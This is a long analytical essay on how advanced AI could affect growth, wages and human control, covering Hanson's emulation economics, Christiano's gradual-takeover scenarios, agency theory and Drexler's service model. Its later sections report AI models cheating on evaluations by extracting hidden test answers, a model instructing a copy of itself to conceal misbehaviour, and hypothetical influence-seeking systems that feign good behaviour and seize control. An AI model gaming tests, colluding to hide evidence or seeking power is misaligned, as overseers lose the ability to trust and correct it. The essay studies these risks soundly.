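He also worked out a version in which technology improves as people produce more, with parameters chosen to match the familiar 16-year doubling time. When machines then take over work worth less than 1 percent of output, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops to 13 months. At 0.24, growth accelerates without limit. If technology instead improves independently of production, the change from 0.25 to 0.241 only shortens the doubling time to 14 years. Nobody knows such parameters to the third decimal place, so this version is better evidence that feedback between production and technology could matter a great deal than of how fast the economy would grow.

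Machines would probably take over jobs gradually. In a more realistic version, jobs form a continuous range, ordered by how large an advantage people have over computers. Hanson supposes that this advantage is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the range as in one a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22 percent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all kinds of job to doing three quarters in four years. Human wages fall by about a quarter over that time, because output per person more than doubles but the share of jobs left to people shrinks to a third of what it was. Wages could rise later if people's advantage grew steeply enough towards the last few jobs.

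### The age of emulations

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson tries to describe the society that would result if emulations were the first cheap form of human-level AI. He expects its economy to double every few weeks, much faster than the 18 months of the earlier model. He bases this estimate instead on the historical trend in growth rates and on the time that factories today need to duplicate their own mass. But a factory relies on mines, power stations and other factories, and the whole chain would have to duplicate itself at that pace. The estimate of a few weeks is therefore less cautious than the 18 months, although both assume that factories can make workers.

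Hanson thinks that the typical emulation will run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, and that the cost of running one will be roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range. The same money would then buy about as much thinking from one brain at a thousand times human speed as from a thousand brains at human speed, which may be why he denies that speed by itself would add much to economic growth. Speed does suit some jobs, and he expects managers and programmers to run fast.

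Fast emulations would have to live close together, because two running at a thousand times human speed must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. Hanson therefore expects nearly all emulations to crowd into a few dense, very hot cities, where cooling pipes fill about half the volume and carry away near-boiling water. They would mostly work and relax in virtual reality, working perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Many would be "spurs", copies that an emulation makes for a single working day and that then end or retire. Emulations would earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, though they needn't feel hunger, sickness or pain.

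The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but a typical emulation would experience it as one or two thousand years. If the economy doubled every three weeks, each doubling would feel to the emulation like nearly sixty years, so its economy would seem to it to grow more slowly than ours seems to us. Its career might last about five weeks of calendar time, which it would experience as a century.

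Humans would live through this at their ordinary pace. Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that all humans would have to retire quickly, but that collectively they would be rich and get richer fast. A person who owned nothing would have no share in that growth. The emulations would leave most of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. Hanson thinks the change could happen within five years once it started, so he wants people to own assets or insurance well beforehand. He says governments could prevent it by restricting copying, but only with strong global coordination and a level of surveillance that would be hard to manage.

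Hanson's *The Age of Em* contains little about the displaced humans and how they would live in retirement. A critic on the economics site Econlib (2016) estimated that biological humans get about 2 percent of the book's space. The critic argued that Hanson tacitly assumes emulations are just as human as we are, and that he would otherwise have given biological humans about half of the book.

### Do wages have to fall?

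Later economists have supported Hanson's expectation of very fast growth more firmly than his expectation of falling wages. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines can replace people throughout production, growth will rise dramatically and human labour's share of income will fall towards zero. A person's wage can still rise while that share shrinks, if total output grows fast enough. The shrinking human share doesn't contradict Hanson's claim that the share of income going to wages will increase, because he counts what emulations earn as wages, whereas Trammell and Korinek count machines as capital.

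Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as everybody else, wages return to their previous level once investors have built enough factories and tools for the larger workforce. If the newcomers have different skills, both groups gain by specialising, and the total wages of the original workers rise. Neither case produces the collapse that Hanson describes.

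A collapse in wages needs another cause, and very cheap robots would be enough. Once robots earn investors more than tools for people do, investors will buy robots instead, which leaves each person with fewer tools. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, if capital earns a third of all income, wages fall when robots improve more than three times as fast as technology in general. Computers in Hanson's example get cheaper about 35 times as fast as general technology improves, so it is unsurprising that wages fall there.

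Scarce land and energy could also drive wages down. In the Epoch AI essay *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considers machines that can replace people in every task, including physical ones. In the short run, these machines may multiply faster than the railways and factories they need. If labour earns 60 percent of income, increasing the workforce tenfold with the same capital lowers the wage by about 60 percent. Investors can eventually build more railways and factories, but the supply of land is fixed.

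However, land scarcity would lower wages only slowly as the economy grew. Trammell and Korinek estimate that natural resources now receive less than 5 percent of income. If the share were exactly 5 percent, the workforce and the capital stock would both have to grow about a millionfold before wages halved, and any improvement in technology would push wages up. That growth would require twenty doublings, which would take thirty years at the pace of Hanson's model and a little over a year at the pace of *The Age of Em*. Wages would fall sooner if land's share of income rose as it became scarcer, which Trammell and Korinek think possible in the long run.

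Barnett thinks wages may well stay high for many years after such machines arrive, because the machines would also speed up innovation. He expects wages to fall eventually because innovation must run into physical limits. Even 1 percent annual growth, sustained for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance that human wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These probabilities are guesses that he did not derive from his algebra.

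Economists who expect jobs to survive often appeal to *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties gain by trading even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't guarantee that a person will earn enough from trade to buy food. Without machine workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labour becomes scarce. If machines can do the work, the lower limit on wages is the cost of the machines' electricity, which may be less than the cost of keeping a human alive.

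The extent of displacement depends heavily on how closely the machines can substitute for people. In Trammell and Korinek's model with scarce land, and with all technical progress going into the machines, human wages keep rising unless the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is very high. If land earns 5 percent of income, the threshold is an elasticity of 20, at which a 1 percent fall in the cost of people relative to machines would lead firms to use about 20 percent more people relative to machines. Emulations would probably exceed that threshold, since a copy of an accountant can do whatever the accountant does. Hanson similarly told Klein that machines very different from people may leave them many jobs, but that emulations are so similar to people that if they are much better at any job, they are probably better at most. A trained AI system with odd strengths and weaknesses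 could leave people more to do, at least until it lost those weaknesses.

So far, AI seems to be helping workers more than replacing them. The economist Luis Garicano made this point in an interview with Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, noting that demand for translators has held up and the number of programmers has not dropped much. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. A low-risk skeptic can take comfort from this, but wages in Hanson's model also rise until machines become cheaper than people. Trammell and Korinek describe a calibration by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise, then fall, and finally stagnate at a low level as automation becomes complete.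 Healthy wages in 2026 count against the idea that machines are already close substitutes for people in general, but they don't show how soon machines might become so.

### How much depends on emulations?

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and AI has instead advanced a long way by training on text and code. In 2016 Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, so emulations would be in high demand for a substantial period. His forecast now looks doubtful, because AI systems already do much of the programming at the companies that make them, while emulation still needs scanning technology and brain science that nobody has.

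Hanson had given his book at least a 5 percent chance of being a useful guide to the future, and after it came out he raised this to 80 percent in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. He argued that old technologies often survive alongside new ones when the work is varied, as walking has survived alongside cars. Artificial software has gained on human brains partly because its hardware keeps improving and ours doesn't. An emulation would run on the same hardware as any other program, so it might take back many of the jobs that people had lost. He thought his description would still be fairly accurate even if emulations earned only 10 percent of world income.

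The argument assumes that AI improves through many specialised tools, an assumption that language models have since made doubtful. Emulations could find work only if brains were still better than the AI of the day at some tasks. If trained systems overtook people at everything first, the economy would already have changed by the time emulations arrived.

Hanson has since relied on emulations less. *AI Risk Again*, written after ChatGPT had alarmed many people, repeats his forecast of much faster growth as an extrapolation of past trends. *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a short statement from the GPT-3 era, says that the world economy could double every few months once AI-run factories could make human-level AI as cheaply as people can hire workers. Hanson allowed that this AI might be based on language models, though he guessed that emulations were "a bit more likely" to reach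 human level first. A commenter on *Why Age of Em Will Happen* doubted that emulations would happen but found their economics useful for thinking about abundant language models.

Any AI that can do human work can be copied, and the hardware to run the copies is accumulating quickly. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. This computing power has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate, it would take about seven years to have enough to run as many virtual workers as there are people with jobs. Software doesn't yet match the brain, though, and many jobs involve physical work, so many more robots would be needed too.

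Hanson's dates are harder to defend than his mechanism. The 2001 paper cites his projection from past growth, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every one to two years. Output still doubles about every fifteen years. By the time of GPT-3, he put human-level AI at roughly 2150 and was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't arrive within thirty years. His reasons were that impressive demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that AI still earned a very small and slowly rising fraction of world income. He would start to worry about displacement once that fraction became high. That may be too late to give much warning, though, if machines can go from a quarter of jobs to three quarters in four years, as in his own example.

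A world of trained AI systems could thus have the growth and falling wages that Hanson describes. But he is cheerful about a world of emulations partly because they would keep the habits and personalities of the people whose brains were copied. He thinks their strange world would contain much more of what most of us count as human value. Systems trained on text and code are not copies of human brains, and what they end up trying to do depends on how people train them.

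## How could humans lose control gradually, without a sudden takeover?

Christiano's forecast in *What failure looks like* starts from how people train AI. Developers try many versions of a system, score them, and keep whatever scores well. Part I describes a "whimper," in which these systems chase easily measured goals. Part II describes a "bang," in which many systems fail at once and humans cannot recover.

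He thinks these are the main dangers if people fail at *intent alignment*, getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. (Humans might also lose control to AI systems that do exactly as they are told, but that is a different problem.) In a comment under *What failure looks like*, he said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe. He also thinks faster progress makes both failures worse. If progress were fast enough, the same things would go wrong inside a single AI lab instead of across the economy.

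### Goals that are easy to measure

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages, see which ones work, and send more of those. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because nobody can quickly check the answer. Trial and error doesn't work, so somebody has to understand the question. Christiano sees the same gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing what they actually control.

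AI widens the gap between what we measure and what we want because it can try far more strategies than people can. Profit is a fair measure of how much good a company does its customers, since the company usually has to please them to make money. But a system that searches hard enough for profit will eventually find that manipulating customers and capturing regulators is more profitable. Similarly, an automated police force that aims to keep complaints low can suppress them and hide its failures.

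People would notice some of this gaming and fix the measures. One commenter imagines an AI that reduces reported crime by making the report form longer. The city would soon notice the trick and might survey residents instead. The AI could then score well by making residents feel safe, whether or not they were. Each fix relies on another measure, and as the systems become more complicated, people can no longer tell whether a fix has worked. They need AI for that too, and they train it by trial and error against yet another measure, perhaps one that covers a longer period. Eventually a serious reform would threaten the scores that millions of AI systems are working to raise, and those systems would work against it.

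Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong. People would get richer for a while. Many would sense that something was off, but the reforms they supported would mostly fail to address the problem, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Intellectuals would argue about whether the AI systems' aims were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Humans would still think and talk about the future they wanted, but this would have less and less effect on what happened.

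In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explains why people would train AI this way. He imagines AI systems running factories and data centres, handling lawsuits and writing most code. Few people would still understand those fields, so the practical way to improve a system would be to let it act and see how things turned out. He concedes that most of us already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works, and that this isn't necessarily bad, but in the world he describes no human would understand one.

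Human organisations pursue what is easy to measure too. Tobias Baumann, commenting on *What failure looks like*, saw no clear reason why advanced AI should make this worse. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly consists of trying things and doing more of what works, but he agreed that AI in general needn't be better at measurable goals. His forecast therefore depends on how people build AI. For instance, a language model can discuss whether Alice would make a good mayor, but developers who train it on users' ratings are again rewarding what users like to hear.

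History also seems to be evidence against his view. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, reports the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that people have relied on more measures of this kind since the industrial revolution, and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This is good evidence that pursuing such measures doesn't soon make people poorer or more miserable. It is weaker evidence about control, because humans were the ones pursuing them and could change course when they disliked the results.

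AI might also help people reason better, which is why the AI researcher Rohin Shah somewhat expected the whimper problem to be solved by default. Carl Shulman, another researcher commenting on the essay, thought that people with fairly well-behaved AI would immediately use it to build better-behaved AI and undo most of the manipulation. He therefore expected either near-complete success or near-complete loss of control, with little in between. But people can only use AI this way if they can check its solutions, and Christiano describes a world where checking has become too hard.

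### Systems that seek influence

Researchers call a trained system's internal way of choosing what to do its policy. Training searches through an enormous number of policies for ones that score well. A policy could, for example, have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible exist in the distant future. If it can predict that developers discard systems with low scores, it will do its training tasks well to avoid being discarded. It will get the same score as a policy whose goal is to do the tasks, so training may keep either one.

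Christiano worries that training could produce *influence-seeking systems*, AI systems that behave usefully because doing so increases their own power. He doesn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals make influence useful, while only a few match what the developers intended. But training changes a system in small steps, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

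Influence-seeking AI systems would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Inspectors can catch an influence-seeking system only while they know or understand something that it doesn't. Once AI systems can outthink human inspectors, people need AI inspectors, and training may make those seek influence as well. Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested in a comment that seeking influence may take more computation than just doing the task, in which case training that penalises wasted computation would partly suppress it.

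At first such systems would be useful, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice, so people would ask them for more. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes people's money and disappears, and people might or might not heed the warning. Meanwhile society would come to rely on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once.

The final loss of control would probably come during a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster. The initial shock would cause a few automated systems to fail, and those failures would put other systems in situations unlike anything in their training, so more would fail. Human panic would make things worse. Influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from seizing what they can than from continuing to behave well. People would rebuild after an ordinary disaster of this size, but after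 this one they would be left with powerful systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned whether the systems would turn on people at all. He argued that those with the most influence have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He pointed out that the world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make such coups likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that many Chinese generals became warlords at around the same time in the early twentieth century without much coordination. He thought leaders of rich democracies refrain from coups mainly because they would gain nothing. Ngo later reread the essay and said he now considered the scenario less likely. He found the essay too vague about which failures would be irreversible and how well the AI systems would have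 to cooperate.

Christiano's later talk addresses part of this complaint by specifying that he means a particular class of AI systems, which developers produce in a certain way. Systems that share their training, or are copies of one model, may well share faults, so they could fail together without coordinating. He also expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring and law enforcement, which leaves people with little to fall back on if those systems have the same fault. He thought humanity would probably survive if every deep-learning system of the day turned on it at once, so the danger he describes comes only after people have handed over far more to AI. Neither his scenario nor the AI researcher Andrew Critch's scenarios about many interacting companies require one AI to be far ahead of the others.

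### The military force behind the story

Shulman complained that Christiano's wording systematically misleads readers into picturing humans peacefully becoming irrelevant. He argued that by the time humans cannot steer their society, any effective army will consist of robots controlled by AI systems, and humans could not defeat them even if they all united. His example of the misreading was a Vox article by the journalist Dylan Matthews, who took Christiano's first scenario to involve human irrelevance but not exactly extinction, and who thought "influence" meant skill at persuading people.

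Christiano mostly agreed. He said that controlling the military is a central example of what he means by influence, that he had failed to convey the end state, and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he didn't want to centre the story on robot armies. He thought humans would probably lose before AI systems could beat a united humanity in open war, because there are easier ways to lose.

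He also thinks that imagining killer robots leads people to see the task as giving AI a goal that rules out killing. He expects that part to be fairly easy in the short run. Developers could train systems to do only things that would look acceptable on video, and the videos might still look fine after humans had lost control of everything that mattered.

He went on to call Part I itself misleading, because its last sentence, about a time when we have spread through the stars, suggests a long decline. He expects dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before a period of explosive growth, so a robot takeover might follow within about a year. He wrote that if machines had surrounded the sun with solar collectors by 2050, nobody would much care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He focused on that short period because it contains the last chance to do anything.

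The whimper is gradual because it happens through many systems and many small steps, but it may be over very quickly. Christiano's view is closer to Yudkowsky's than the word "whimper" suggests. A commenter quotes a later clarification in which Christiano treats the catastrophic version of Part I as a kind of power-seeking by AI, and says this is the main way the loss of control would become permanent. If so, a society that was only chasing bad measures might still recover, and a lasting loss of control depends on systems like those described in Part II.

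### Would smarter agents leave people worse off?

Hanson thought economists had already studied this problem and found it manageable. In his reply, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he treats AI systems as agents in the economist's sense, meaning anyone you pay to act for you, such as a lawyer or a manager. An *agency rent* is what an agent gains beyond its ordinary pay because its employer can't see everything it knows and does. The employer can also lose without the agent gaining, for example when a manager pursues the wrong plan because the right one is hard to specify.

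Invented numbers can illustrate Hanson's argument. Suppose a business produces 100, and its owner loses 10 to rents and mistakes of this kind and keeps 90. The owner then hires AI managers who double output to 200. Hanson expects losses to grow roughly in line with output, so they would rise to 20 and the owner would keep 180. The owner would be worse off than before only if losses rose above 110. Hanson took Christiano to be predicting losses of this sort large enough to be apocalyptic, and he knew of nothing in the research on agency to support that.

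According to Hanson, economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, but intelligence isn't one of them. Agents are harder to manage when, for example, they can hide what they do, nobody else could replace them, or they can easily coordinate with one another. Economists' models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, which he describes as infinitely smart, and the rents these agents gain are typically modest. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old who needs advisers to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child does worse with smarter advisers, and he suspects the opposite.

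But an agent in one of these models is "infinitely smart" only in a narrow sense. It chooses perfectly from a list of actions the economist has written down, such as working hard or slacking off, and the employer nearly always knows the list as well. It can't do something nobody had thought of. In one example from the AI literature, people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that such a case is easy to model but teaches economists little, because the disaster follows at once from the assumption that the employer is unaware of the action. He warned against reading the research as evidence that such a disaster can't happen.

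Most of this research also doesn't fit the case of the twelve-year-old well. Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the employer reasons less well than the agent and found only two papers, even with help from specialists. Economists more often study a capable firm dealing with a fallible worker or customer. A commenter on their essay argues that real employers are often unaware of things, and that economists would have filled the gap if it mattered much. This argument has some merit, but experience with human employees covers only a small range of intelligence.

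Some items on Hanson's list could make AI systems easier to manage than people, and others could make them harder. Anyone can copy a model, so any single copy is easy to replace, and an owner could have several compete for a job and choose the one that would take the smallest rent. However, copies of one model may coordinate easily, and rents tend to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor.

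### Richer people with a shrinking share

When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether he was predicting enormous agency rents, he said he wasn't. He expects AI to make humans richer in absolute terms unless there is a conflict, just as a rising China makes Americans richer. He worries that humans, who used to be the only superpower, would now have a competitor that had grown rich through agency rents. People care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth.

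Agency rents can have this effect even if they stay modest. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that humans own wealth of 100 that earns 20 percent a year. The AI systems that manage it take a tenth of the earnings as rent. Humans spend half of what remains and save the rest, so their wealth grows 9 percent a year. The AI systems save everything and also earn 20 percent a year on what they own.

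| Years | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 237 | 70 | 77% |
| 20 | 560 | 595 | 48% |
| 30 | 1,327 | 4,075 | 25% |
| 40 | 3,141 | 26,152 | 11% |

After forty years humans are 31 times as rich as they were and own about a ninth of everything. Hanson's argument doesn't rule this out, since rents always take a tenth of what human wealth earns. But the example depends heavily on how much people save. If they saved all their income, AI systems would need about 41 years to catch up with them instead of about 20. The example also assumes AI systems can keep what they gain. An AI that its owner switches off after each task has no savings, although a system might hold influence in other forms, such as control of computers.

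Hanson and Christiano agree that without agency rents, the wealth AI creates would go mostly to whoever owns the AI. They disagree about what happens once AI systems have some wealth and influence of their own. Economists' models can help estimate how large the rents will be, but not what the agents will later do with them. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who spends her earnings on a gun and shoots her employer, a serious harm that isn't an agency rent.

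The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that agency models assume someone will enforce contracts. He thought the history of monarchy was a better guide to what happens when nobody does. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector took the throne from him in 1483 and became Richard III. Edward's case shows that a child with smart advisers is safest when he can turn to courts and police. It doesn't show that he was overthrown because he was less able than Richard, since advisers have also overthrown many adult rulers.

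Carlier and Davidson accept that the models assume enforcement, but they expect people to notice if they can't enforce contracts with AI systems and to stop using those systems. They add that other AI systems could do the enforcing. A commenter replied that people might keep using the systems anyway if the losses were small and the benefits large. That seems likely, since people already use plenty of software whose makers they could never successfully sue. And enforcement by AI works only if the enforcers are trustworthy, which is in doubt in Part II.

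Hanson shows that smarter agents need not leave their employers poorer, and he is right that nobody has shown that intelligence alone makes agents harder to manage. But his argument doesn't bear on Christiano's claim about shares of influence, and it assumes working institutions, which Christiano expects AI to take over. Christiano still has to give reasons to expect that AI systems will want things that people don't want, or that they will fight for them, because these gaps in Hanson's argument don't establish either.

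Researchers still use agency theory. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the theory is well suited to hidden information and conflicting goals among AI agents. But experiments are needed to learn what today's systems do when they can raise a score without serving its purpose. Hanson also argued that it was too early to work on the problem, much as it would have been too early to worry about cars in the year 1000. That argument is much weaker now, because developers can study systems that misbehave.

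### Do current systems chase the score?

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how capable OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol was, but the model cheated so often that METR could not get a reliable result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

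METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it left them out, it got 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

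This is a small example of the problem in Part I. A score meant to measure ability came to reflect cheating as well. METR usually marks cheating as failure, but that works only when it detects the cheating. In this case METR did notice, and people could still look at what the model had done and see that it was wrong. Christiano expects repairs to work for a while, so this success fits his forecast about as well as it fits a more hopeful one. The model's tasks also had clear right answers, unlike most of what people want from a police force or a parliament.

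GPT-5.6 Sol may not be typical either. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model tested with the same basic setup, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate at which models exploited the test ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent of attempts for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models solved over 86 percent of the tasks, so a model can do well on such tests without cheating.

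These rates don't reveal a general tendency. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text-based games and found that how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict what it would do in another. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), warns against combining rates from different kinds of cheating, and notes that the reported cases don't separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training or the choice of tasks. So such figures don't yet show that smarter systems chase scores more.

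AI models seem more likely to cheat on harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times each on twenty coding tasks. All but two tasks drew signs of cheating from at least one model, and harder tasks tended to draw them from more models. The count is probably somewhat too high, because some of the flagged behaviour looks more like ordinary engineering. Cheating can also spread beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to exploit their reward during training also did so in other coding tests. They did it less often on the harder test, perhaps because cheating was more difficult there. If people mostly give AI the work that they find too hard to do or check themselves, these results are a reason to expect more cheating on that work.

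The evidence for influence-seeking systems is much weaker. A model that breaks into a hidden test acts as if its goal is to pass, and there is no sign that it is trying to gain power for later. One commenter under *What failure looks like* recalled an AI in a boat-racing game that kept collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. A system trying to win its developers' trust would have finished. Open cheating in 2026 also points away from influence-seeking, because a careful influence-seeking system would avoid being caught.

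One incident comes closer. OpenAI told METR about cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR nevertheless found it partly reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication, though METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

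In his talk, Christiano describes the same two possible outcomes when developers give a low score to a system they catch behaving badly. The system may learn to behave, or it may learn which kinds of bad behaviour people are likely to catch, and he doesn't know which of these training would produce. *Coding or Cheating?* reports that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had complained about. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic fixed the problem, but models that had learned to cheat only where nobody would notice could produce the same results. Testing a model before its release can't show which explanation is right. METR thinks that would take deep access to the developers' internal systems.

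## Would AI delivered as separate services leave humans in charge?

Christiano's story depends on AI systems that pursue goals in the world over long periods, and Drexler doubts that anyone needs to build such systems. In *Reframing superintelligence* he argues that people could get practically everything they want from advanced AI through many separate services, each of which does a limited task for a client and then stops. One service might translate a document, and another might check a bridge design for errors.

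### General ability without a general agent

One of Drexler's main examples is a translation system that could know more than any human about psychology, history and chemistry, because such knowledge helps with difficult texts, and still only translate. He expects training for quality and efficiency to keep it on task, since thinking about anything else would waste computing power. That seems right when the score used in training closely matches the task. But when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting the hidden answers was an efficient way to pass, so pressure for efficiency could just as well have encouraged the cheating.

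No single service has to be good at everything. The collection is general because some services develop new ones. Drexler says "comprehensive" in his model means much the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

He also separates learning from doing. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for already knowing how to do something. These abilities are hard to separate in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a version that no longer changes. If a thousand self-driving cars send their experience to one development centre, it gathers experience a thousand times as fast as a single car could. The centre can also spread the cost of training over the whole fleet and test each new version before releasing it. A car that learned only from its own trips couldn't compete. The separation also helps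 people keep control, because the system they use is the same one they tested.

AI can also speed up its own development without any system changing itself. Drexler describes AI research as many loosely connected tasks, such as finding better training algorithms, designing chips and writing tests, none of which requires an AI that can do everything. One service might discover a better training method, a second might use it to train a better chip designer, and the new chips would make the next round of research cheaper. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), compared this to Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, where he replaced tiny self-copying robots with tiny factories.

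Drexler argues that a self-modifying general agent would be harder to build than separate services, because developers would have to fit the skills of a whole research field into one system. He also sees no useful work that the agent could do but the services couldn't. He therefore denies that such an agent would drive progress.

### A request for a new drug

*Reframing superintelligence* discusses engineering design and biomedical research in separate chapters. Together, the chapters suggest how AI services might handle a request for a cancer drug.

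| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Discuss what the drug should achieve and suggest possible aims | Which cancer to target and how much to spend |
| Specification | Turn the conversation into technical requirements, including things people want but forget to mention | Whether the requirements match what they meant |
| Design | Propose molecules, simulate and score them, and reuse earlier designs from a shared library | Usually nothing |
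| Criticism | Compete to find faults, and predict which effects people would object to | Which candidates to take further |
| Experiments | Plan and run tests and analyse the results | Whether to test on animals and patients |
| Use | Explain the evidence and watch for unexpected harm | Regulators decide on approval, and doctors and patients on treatment |

Drexler contrasts this with Nate Soares's example, in which someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer and it steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody would have to give the whole job to one system. Kidnapping people wouldn't help the service that proposes molecules do its task, and the law already requires people to approve experiments on patients, so human oversight is part of the job.

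However, McCluskey thought that stopping for people to check each part might delay a cancer cure by hours or even months, compared with an agent that did everything itself. He hadn't found a realistic case where the delay would give people a strong incentive to use the agent, but the cancer example came close enough to unsettle him.

People can also decide badly if the services mislead them. Drexler proposes changing how developers score advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest account of a good treatment persuades 30 percent of patients, who each gain ten months of life, while an exaggerated account of a weaker treatment persuades 90 percent, who each gain six months. If developers score the service on the average gain among everyone it advises, the exaggerated account scores higher, at 5.4 months to 3. If they score it on the average gain among patients who follow the advice,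 the honest account scores higher, at 10 months to 6, and persuading more people no longer raises the score.

This method works only if the companies selling advice want it to be honest. Drexler concedes that companies competing for customers will often do better with advice that is appealing but harmful, as news sites already do with false stories that spread widely. The table also holds only if people can judge what the services give them. Christiano expects people to lose that ability as the work becomes too complicated for any human to follow.

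### Thorough automation without a forecast of lost control

In the drug example, people make decisions at nearly every stage but do hardly any of the work. Drexler expects AI to automate human tasks step by step, perhaps thoroughly, and AI services to eventually surpass humans across the whole range of tasks. He reasons that if AI can eventually take over any human task, it can take over all of AI research, which consists of human tasks.

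He sees no obvious limit on how fast this could go. People wouldn't have to take part in each round of basic research, because a better training algorithm doesn't affect the world until someone uses it. They could set aims and watch for trouble from outside the loop without slowing it down, though the process would move much faster than they do. He also accepts that accelerating progress could concentrate AI capabilities in few hands, and that these capabilities could give someone a decisive strategic advantage.

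Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) presents a more modest version of Drexler's model. In it, services each solve certain research problems, but human researchers are still needed to combine the results. Alexander thinks automating all of AI research would be an odd project that few would choose. Drexler's own text, however, treats full automation as the natural end of a trend that has already started.

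Drexler's model therefore implies that most people could lose their work to AI, but it doesn't forecast that humans will lose control. They might stay in charge as clients who say what they want and choose among proposals. He expects senior decision makers, such as presidents and chief executives, to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them. But we can infer little from the model about whether people without jobs would have any influence over those leaders.

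### Broad tasks and large innovations

Hanson regards Drexler's argument as similar to his own, but *How Lumpy AI Services?* distinguishes them. Hanson argues against foom on the grounds that innovations are rarely lumpy, while Drexler argues that tasks needn't be lumpy either. A task is lumpy if one system has to do many different things together because dividing the work would be much less efficient.

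Hanson's claim that no AI project will get far ahead of the others is independent of Drexler's claim that no AI needs a goal broad enough to make it dangerous. Ten firms could each build an agent with wide-ranging goals and stay within a few months of one another, without any foom. A firm could also make one enormous discovery that puts it far ahead, and use it to sell narrow services.

Alexander illustrates Drexler's side by comparing machines with the human body. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately and did better at all three. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes, drew the opposite lesson from computer vision and language processing, where systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems people assembled from parts. He thought services would probably come first, because they need less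 computing power, but that a single agent would later beat them at most tasks. Another critic added that if many services need the same abilities, merging the services is more efficient.

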